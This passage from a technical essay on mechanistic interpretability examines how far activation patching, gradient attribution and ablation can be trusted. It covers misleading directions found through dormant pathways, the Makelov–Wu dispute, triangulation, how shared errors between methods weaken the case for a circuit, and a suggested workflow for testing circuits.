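|---|---|---|---|---|
| First natural A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second natural A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
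| Either natural B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B after the intervention | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B after the intervention | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The intervention changes the model's output from B to A for both B inputs. For the first, the change passes only through unit 3, which no natural input activates. Unit 3 computes max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄), and the intervention pushes h₄ to −0.5, although its natural values are 0 and 1. Someone who looked only at the output would conclude that the added direction carries the model's normal signal for A. For the second B input, the change passes through unit 1, as the signal for a real A does.

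Grant and colleagues report that the effect disappears when they move the altered state to the nearest mixture of natural A states, and they take this as confirmation that the departure caused the effect. In this example, however, the nearest mixture is the exact midpoint of the two A states, the only point between them that scores zero. The control would therefore fail even if the direction were right, so the activity of unit 3 is better evidence that the departure caused the effect.

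The altered state can also look harmless until the context changes. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a third class, C, and an extra contextual input. The altered state switches from A to C when that input exceeds 0.75, while the natural states don't switch until it reaches at least 1.25. Testing only inputs below 0.75 would miss the difference. They suggest reporting how far an intervention departs from natural activations and repeating it in varied contexts, but they have no general method for identifying harmful departures.

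### A dormant pathway

A direction can even pass all three of the usual measurements while working through a pathway the model doesn't use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied patches that replace only the part of an activation along one direction v. With v scaled to length 1, the patched activation is

a + [v · (a′ − a)] v

Researchers often find the direction v by training it to change the model's answer in the desired way. Makelov and colleagues warn that training can combine two unrelated directions, where the first differs between the two prompts but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but has the same value on both prompts. Patching along the combined direction uses the difference in the first to change the second.

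The example is a network that copies its input x. Its hidden units are (x, 0, x), and its output is 2 × unit 2 + unit 3. Unit 3 does the copying, because unit 1 has no effect on the output and unit 2 is always zero. The table compares patching unit 3 with patching a misleading direction made from units 1 and 2, using values from a run on input 5 in a run on input 1.

| Measurement | Unit 3, (0, 0, 1) | Misleading direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2 |
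|---|---|---|
| Hidden units after the patch | (1, 0, 5) | (3, 2, 1) |
| Output after the patch | 5 | 5 |
| Output estimated by attribution patching | 5 | 5 |
| Output after zero ablation along the direction | 0 | 0 |

Activation patching, gradient attribution and ablation agree exactly on both directions. The gradient estimate is exact because the network is linear. Ablation succeeds even along the misleading direction, because it pushes unit 2 to −0.5, which cancels unit 3's output. All three methods move the activation along the same direction, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error. Patching the units separately shows that units 1 and 2 have no effect on their own, while unit 3 has the full effect.

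Makelov and colleagues argue that such directions should be common in MLP blocks. In GPT-2 small, each block has 3,072 neurons but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on the block's output. On the indirect object task, they found a direction in one MLP block that seemed to encode the position of a name, although the block contributes almost nothing to the circuit that Wang and colleagues traced. Patching the whole block is therefore a useful check. If patching one direction has a large effect but patching the whole block doesn't, the first patch may have separated signals that normally cancel, or activated one that is normally inactive.

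### The published reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling these results illusions. Makelov and colleagues test a direction by removing the part that the next weights map to zero and patching along what remains. If most of the effect disappears, they count the direction as illusory. Wu and colleagues show that unit 3 in the copying network can fail this test. Patching along its remaining part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5.

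That result depends on leaving the remaining vector at its reduced length. Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales it to length 1, which they expect to make the problem worse. But the rescaled patch gives 5, so unit 3 passes. The misleading direction also passes, and without rescaling it outputs 2.6, which is better than unit 3. Wu and colleagues are right that the test can't identify the correct direction in this network, but not for the reason they give.

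Wu and colleagues also dispute the evidence from GPT-2. The patches in MLP blocks produced the intended name in only 0% to 4.2% of cases, while the unmodified model solves the task 91.6% of the time. They interpret the low success rate as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had measured how far the patch shifted the logit difference, which can change substantially without changing the model's answer. The low success rate weakens the claim that training found a convincing false representation, but it doesn't explain the shift in logit difference.

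The deeper disagreement is about what a patch should reveal. Wu and colleagues argue that natural activations vary partly in directions that later layers ignore, so a faithful representation may include such directions. They also argue that a patch's unexpected effects are facts about the network. This is reasonable if the goal is to learn how the network responds to interventions. But a circuit claim is about which parts produce the behaviour in an ordinary run. In the copying network, unit 2 does not help produce it, even though patching through that unit gives the right answer.

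Makelov and colleagues don't reject patching along single directions. On the same task, they found a direction that encodes the name's position, and they supported this finding with further experiments on how the model uses the direction, rather than relying on the change in the final answer. A circuit that Wang and colleagues had already traced helped them by indicating where the position signal should be.

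## How much agreement between methods adds to a circuit claim

In the copying network, activation patching, gradient attribution and ablation all produced the same result for a direction that the network doesn't use, so counting the methods that agree is a poor way to judge a circuit claim. A better test is how likely the same methods would be to agree if the claim were false, which depends on the errors they share. Psychologists, epidemiologists and philosophers of science have worked on this problem for decades, and much of what they found applies to circuit claims.

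### Triangulation

Researchers use "triangulation", a term borrowed from surveying, to mean checking one result with several methods. In an early systematic treatment from psychology, *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) argued that every test score reflects both the trait of interest and the method of measuring it. Agreement between two very similar methods shows only that a measurement is reliable, while agreement between two very different ones is evidence that it measures the right thing. Most comparisons fall in between. Agreement between noising and attribution patching is mostly evidence of reliability, because both estimate the same number from the same prompts.

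Campbell and Fiske also required measures of different traits to differ. One of their examples is a 1937 study of animal drives. Hunger and thirst, both measured on an activity wheel, correlated at 0.87, about as highly as each measure correlated with itself on a retest. Hunger on the wheel and hunger in an obstruction box correlated at only 0.48, so the scores depended heavily on the apparatus. Li and Subramani's component circuits fail in the same way, since EAP-IG circuits for different tasks overlapped more than EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task. Detecting this problem requires testing more than one task, no matter how many methods are used.

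*Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology* (Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith, 2017) defines triangulation as combining approaches whose main sources of bias are different and largely unrelated. It works best when the biases point in opposite directions. For example, a study of whether an exposure causes bowel cancer might compare patients with the general population. Patients may over-report exposures they suspect of causing cancer, which exaggerates the risk. Comparing them with people who have other cancers reduces this bias but may understate the risk, because the exposure might cause those cancers too. If both comparisons show a higher risk, neither bias easily explains it.

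Gradients sometimes allow a similar check. If the output rises steeply at first and then flattens as an activation changes, the gradient at the start gives too high an estimate of the total change and the gradient at the end gives too low an estimate, so the exact effect lies between the two. This works only if the curve bends one way. On the S-shaped curve from the toy examples, both estimates are too low because the curve is flat at both ends.

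Lawlor and colleagues explicitly exclude running several statistical methods on one dataset from triangulation, because the same measurement errors and unmeasured differences between people affect all of them. By this standard, comparing attribution patching, integrated gradients and exact noising on one set of prompt pairs tests how sensitive the result is to the calculation, but it isn't triangulation. *A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* adds that researchers should choose complementary approaches in advance. Otherwise they can stop as soon as two methods happen to agree.

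### Shared steps and conflicting results

Philosophers of science call a result robust when several independent methods support it. Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, traces the idea back to Aristotle. Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, credit Wimsatt with the term "pseudorobustness" for results that seem robust only because the methods share a weak step.

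One of their cases is the mesosome, a structure that cell biologists reported inside bacteria in the 1950s and 1960s. They saw it with both electron and light microscopes, in cells preserved in several ways. Most biologists now think it was an artefact of a preparation technique that these observations shared. In another case, Avery, MacLeod and McCarty argued in 1944 that DNA could turn one type of bacteria into another. They had six kinds of evidence, but all six came from the same purified extract, and critics pointed out that it might contain up to 5% protein. Their conclusion was still right, which shows that a shared step can weaken the evidence for a true claim.

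Every method that swaps activations between the two prompts in a pair will miss a component that carries only what the prompts share, so these methods can agree on a circuit that leaves it out.

Stegenga (2009), in *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance*, doubts that robustness helps much in practice. Scientists often can't tell whether two methods are independent, partly because they calibrate new techniques against old ones. Researchers judge attribution patching, for example, by how closely it reproduces exact patching. Methods also often conflict, and there is no general rule for combining their results. For instance, clinical experience suggested that influenza spreads by contact, while mathematical models suggested that it could spread through the air. Stegenga calls robustness "worse than useless" in such cases, because the conflict comes from having several kinds of evidence.

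*Robust and Discordant Evidence* (2022) replies that robustness is still a useful aim of inquiry. This is more convincing for circuits than for influenza, because researchers can rerun a network as often as they like and already know what causes many of the disagreements between methods.

### The effect of shared errors

A calculation shows how much shared errors can matter. Suppose a fifth of a model's heads belong to a circuit, close to the 18% (26 of 144) in GPT-2 small's indirect object circuit. Suppose also that each method selects 80% of the heads that belong and 20% of those that don't. Of 1,000 heads, 200 belong.

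- One method selects 160 of the 200 heads that belong and 160 of the 800 that don't. A selected head has a probability of 0.50 of belonging.
- Three methods with independent errors all select about 102 heads that belong and 6 that don't, giving a probability of 0.94.
- If all three methods make exactly the same errors in half of cases and independent errors in the rest, they all select about 131 heads that belong and 83 that don't. The probability is only 0.61.

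Each positive result multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2, or 4. Stegenga and Menon show that these factors can be multiplied together if the results are independent both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. Using different equipment doesn't guarantee that independence. In one of their examples, half the suspects in a murder come from La Jolla. Blond hair and type A blood are each more common among the La Jolla suspects (60% against 40%), but only 20% of them have both, compared with 40% of the other suspects. Each clue alone raises the probability that the murderer is from La Jolla from 0.50 to 0.60, but together they lower it to 0.33, even though the hair and blood tests are unrelated.

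The next table extends the calculation to other numbers of methods, assuming that every method selects the head.

| Methods that agree | Independent errors | Errors shared in half of cases | Errors always shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 10 | More than 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.50 |

In the middle column, ten methods give less support than three. Ten methods that are each wrong a fifth of the time would rarely all agree if their errors were independent. Unanimous agreement therefore suggests that this is a case where they share errors, and then ten methods give no more support than one.

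The 80% figure assumes that false positives and misses are equally likely, but their rates differ in real methods. Suppose noising selects only half of the heads that belong to the circuit, because the others have substitutes, and 5% of those that don't belong. A positive result then raises the probability that a head belongs from 0.20 to 0.71, while a negative one lowers it only to 0.12. A second method that misses exactly the same heads leaves it at 0.12. When both methods miss heads that have substitutes, this therefore mostly affects claims that a component doesn't matter. Nobody knows the true error rates in ordinary language models, so these numbers illustrate how shared errors change a conclusion but can't be used to evaluate a real circuit.

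Some philosophers doubt that probabilistic independence is the right way to judge agreement between methods. Schupbach, in *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence*, argues that it misses the kind of diversity that makes a result robust, and proposes an account based on eliminating rival explanations. Kuorikoski and Marchionni, in *Evidential Diversity and the Triangulation of Phenomena*, similarly defend triangulation as a way to control for the likely errors of each procedure. These accounts are easier to apply than a probability calculation. If noising gives a head a large effect, a rival explanation is that the corrupted prompt changed more than the researcher intended. Exact patching with a different prompt pair can rule that out, but attribution patching on the same pair can't.

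### What each pair of methods shares

The table shows what common pairs of methods share when run in the usual way. "State of the rest" refers to whether everything outside the component starts from the clean or the corrupted prompt. Attribution patching here uses the gradient from the clean run.

| Pair | Prompt pair | Output measure | State of the rest | Choice of component | Blindness to redundancy |
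|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noising and attribution patching | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Noising and zero ablation | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attribution patching and zero ablation | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Noising and denoising | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Denoising and zero ablation | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Attribution patching and whole-prompt integrated gradients | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
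| Single and joint zero ablation | None used | Yes | Yes | No | Not if the group includes the substitute |

Denoising and zero ablation share the least of any pair that measures single components. Noising and attribution patching share everything in the table.

Changing the method doesn't change the output measure, so the researcher has to vary that separately, for example by checking whether a rise in the logit difference comes from a higher logit for the right answer or a lower one for the wrong answer. Researchers also normally run the methods on the same clean prompts, so any peculiarity of that sample can affect all the results. If the researcher measures only whole heads, none of the methods will show that a head does two unrelated jobs.

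### Agreement that algebra guarantees

Some comparisons can't fail. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, trained small transformers on sequences of brackets and compared two scores for each component. One was the effect of mean ablation on the loss. The other was integrated gradients along the path from the component's average activation μ to its actual activation *a*, with the other components left at their usual values. If M is the loss as a function of this activation,

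mean-ablation effect: M(μ) − M(a)

integrated gradients from μ to *a*: M(a) − M(μ)

These are the same number apart from the sign. The correlation between prediction and measurement was above 0.9995 in all five networks, and McCann calls this a tautology. The correlation confirms that the code works and that 32 steps are enough, but it gives no evidence about the mechanism.

McCann also tested attribution patching, which isn't guaranteed to agree with ablation. Its correlation with mean ablation ranged from −0.63 to 0.59 across the five networks. In Pythia-70M it was 0.05, compared with 0.98 for integrated gradients, though that comparison covers only six layers and eight text samples. McCann attributes the poor agreement to the small, noisy gradients of a fully trained network. Using the loss as the output measure probably contributes, because training drives the loss towards a minimum,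 where slopes are small. McCann recommends integrated gradients as the default way to predict patching effects, although exact ablation takes less compute for a single component.

A more useful test, because it could fail, used integrated gradients in one network to predict ablation effects in others with different random starting weights, after aligning their internal coordinates. The correlations fell to between 0.52 and 0.69, far below McCann's threshold of 0.99.

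*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* contains a similar identity. It scores each of ten heads in GPT-2 small by its contribution when different sets of the other heads are mean-ablated. The score for a head on its own is the gain from restoring it when all ten are ablated. The paper compares this with a patching score that is algebraically identical, as it acknowledges, so their rank correlation is exactly 1.000 in all five samples of prompts. Only the scores for combinations of heads could add information. For instance, they suggest that the duplicate token head and the induction head can partly substitute for each other.

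Researchers can usually spot such cases by writing out both scores as formulas. They can also repeat the comparison in a network with random weights, where an identity will still hold even though the network has learned nothing.

### What disagreements suggest

When two methods disagree, the direction of the disagreement often suggests a cause that a further experiment can test.

| Disagreement | Likely explanation | Follow-up test |
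|---|---|---|
| Small gradient estimate, large exact patching effect | Saturation: the output is flat near the starting value | Move the activation in steps and record the output at each one |
| Small noising effect, large denoising effect | Redundancy: other parts do the same job in the clean run | Ablate the suspected substitutes, then noise the component again |
| Large noising effect, small denoising effect | Serial dependence: the component needs other parts that the corrupted run lacks | Restore it together with a suspected partner, or use a corrupted prompt that keeps more of the sentence |
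| Large zero-ablation effect, small patching effect | The component does something that both prompts need, or zero is an unnatural activation | Try mean ablation, then a prompt pair that differs in the suspected information |
| Large effect from patching one direction, small effect from patching the whole component | An unnatural activation opens an unused pathway, or the patch separates signals that normally cancel | See which later units respond and whether natural inputs activate them |
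| Joint ablation effect much larger than the sum of single effects | Redundancy within the group, or an all-or-nothing output measure | Repeat with the logit difference, then remeasure each part with the others removed |

These explanations aren't exhaustive, and more than one can apply. L9H9's results fit redundancy, but stronger opposition from L10H7 in the clean run probably contributes too. Repeating the noising run with L10H7 fixed at its clean output would show how much of the difference comes from that opposition.

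Two methods can also disagree because they measure different things. Lawlor and colleagues discuss three kinds of study on blood pressure and heart disease. The estimated benefit of the same reduction in blood pressure was largest in genetic studies, smaller in studies that followed people over time and smallest in drug trials. The likely biases would have exaggerated the last two estimates, so they couldn't explain this order. Exposure time could explain it, because the genetic differences had acted for about 55 years on average, while the follow-up studies covered about 13 years and the trials about 5. Noising and denoising likewise measure a component in different contexts, so averaging their results would hide the most useful information.

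### A working order

The order below starts with the measurements that need the least compute and leaves those that need more for a short list of components. Before starting, the researcher should choose the output measure, decide what counts as a large effect and set some prompts aside.

1. **Screen with gradients.** Run attribution patching from both the clean and the corrupted prompt, because the slope for a redundant component can be zero on the clean one. In a model as small as GPT-2 small, skip this step and patch every head exactly.
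2. **Patch the top components and a random sample of the rest.** The sample shows whether the screen is missing important components. If none of 60 randomly chosen components has a large effect, the researcher can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the unselected ones do.
3. **Patch in both directions.** This separates redundancy from serial dependence in simple cases. Include the random sample, since a component may matter in only one direction.
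4. **Ablate jointly and conditionally.** Compare the joint effect of each suspected group with the sum of its single effects. Then remove the main group and remeasure the other components, as in conditional co-ablation, to look for substitutes outside it.
5. **Test the circuit on new prompts.** Use the prompts set aside at the start, along with new templates and a different kind of corruption.

The random sample has to grow with the number of components. GPT-2 small has 36,864 MLP neurons, so a 5% bound corresponds to more than 1,800 of them. Lowering the bound to 0.1%, or about 37 neurons, takes a sample of roughly 3,000. The random-subset check that Kramár and colleagues proposed may need fewer runs if effects are roughly additive.

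Patching the top components more often than the rest also biases any average over all components. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) corrects for this by weighting the results. Suppose a researcher wants the average effect of 1,000 components, but draws 30% of the samples from the 30 with the highest gradient scores and 70% from the whole set. Each of the top 30 has a probability of 0.0107 per draw instead of 0.001, so its results get a weight of 0.001/0.0107, or about 0.09. The others get a weight of about 1.43. The weighted average then estimates the same quantity as uniform sampling would.

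Testing many components also increases the chance that one looks important by luck. With a simple bound that Asiaee gives, estimating a patching score between 0 and 1 to within 0.05 with 95% confidence requires 738 prompts for one head chosen in advance. Scanning all 144 heads requires 1,732 prompts if every estimate must be that accurate with the same overall confidence. Bounds that adapt to how much the scores vary can require far fewer.

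Precise scores don't help choose between candidate circuits if the test can't tell them apart. Asiaee patched clean values into five indirect object circuits of 3 to 13 heads in otherwise corrupted runs, and all five recovered between 95.9% and 97.2% of the clean behaviour. The smallest circuit contains only the three name movers, whose clean outputs already include the results of earlier heads, so this test gives little reason to include the rest of the circuit. Noising the earlier heads, by patching corrupted values into them during a clean run, would test whether the behaviour depends on them.

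The working order can still miss mechanisms in which no component has an effect by itself in either direction, such as two alternative routes that each need two components. Finding these mechanisms requires either testing groups of components from the start or having a hypothesis about which components work together.

### Stating the assumptions

Asiaee distinguishes between estimating an effect and identifying a mechanism. More prompts improve the estimate, but a mechanism can be identified only if unlimited data would single out one explanation. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) propose that authors say whether their claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list its assumptions, test at least one of them, and explain what would change if an assumption failed.

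For activation patching, they list three assumptions:

- The chosen components account for all the causal pathways.
- The patch doesn't activate a pathway that is normally dormant.
- The output measure reflects the property of interest.

The misleading direction in the copying network violates the second assumption.

Lin and Liu examined ten interpretability papers and found none with a section on such assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Half used a validation score, such as faithfulness, to support a causal claim without explaining why the score would justify it. A second audit of 30 papers also found no such section, but its coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, so they couldn't have seen one in the main text.

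They also criticise Wang and colleagues for not stating the assumption that the indirect object circuit covers every pathway. Wang and colleagues tested the circuit's completeness and published sets of heads for which it failed the test, which is more useful than stating the assumption. The valuable part of the proposal is testing an assumption and saying what follows if it is wrong, since a list of assumptions alone could easily become boilerplate.

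Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, ask authors to specify three things. For a noising result on L9H9, they would be:

- The quantity measured, such as the average fall in the logit difference when the head receives its value from a sentence with three unrelated names.
- The kinds of intervention allowed, such as swapping the whole output of one head.
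- The explanations that those interventions can't tell apart.

They illustrate the last item with two iron filings, only one of them magnetised. Looking at the filings or weighing them won't show which one is magnetised, but a magnet will. Similarly, ablating one component at a time can't distinguish a perfect backup from an irrelevant component, but ablating the backup after its primary can. A further method therefore adds most if it separates explanations that the earlier results left open.

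### Whether the circuit has to be unique

Even a strict test can leave many explanations open. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit by deleting everything outside it. They found 85 circuits with perfect accuracy. On average, there were 536 consistent ways to assign logic gates to each circuit's neurons.

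The count was not limited to minimal circuits, so some of the 85 may differ only by connections that do nothing. The test also checks only whether a circuit works alone, not whether the full network needs it. But simplicity didn't single out one explanation in these experiments. Networks with larger hidden layers had far more candidates, while networks trained to compute several gates at once had fewer, so the number in a language model is hard to predict from these results.

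One response is to stop requiring a unique circuit. Méloux and colleagues discuss as an option the pragmatic view that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict or control the model. They use this view to interpret the dispute over misleading directions, in which Wu and colleagues defended their method partly by arguing that it still supports prediction and control.

Pragmatism, which gives up on finding a unique circuit, works well when the goal is a specific change to the model. Marks and colleagues removed features related to gender from a classifier, and its accuracy on balanced biographies showed that the edit had worked. It didn't matter whether removing other features would have worked equally well. Pragmatism is weaker when people want to rely on an explanation in untested situations. Joshi and colleagues point out that ablating a circuit can suppress a behaviour on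 the test prompts but fail to do so on different ones. A pragmatic researcher can skip some of the tests that separate rival mechanisms, but needs to test on a wider range of new prompts because the claim then depends entirely on its predictions.
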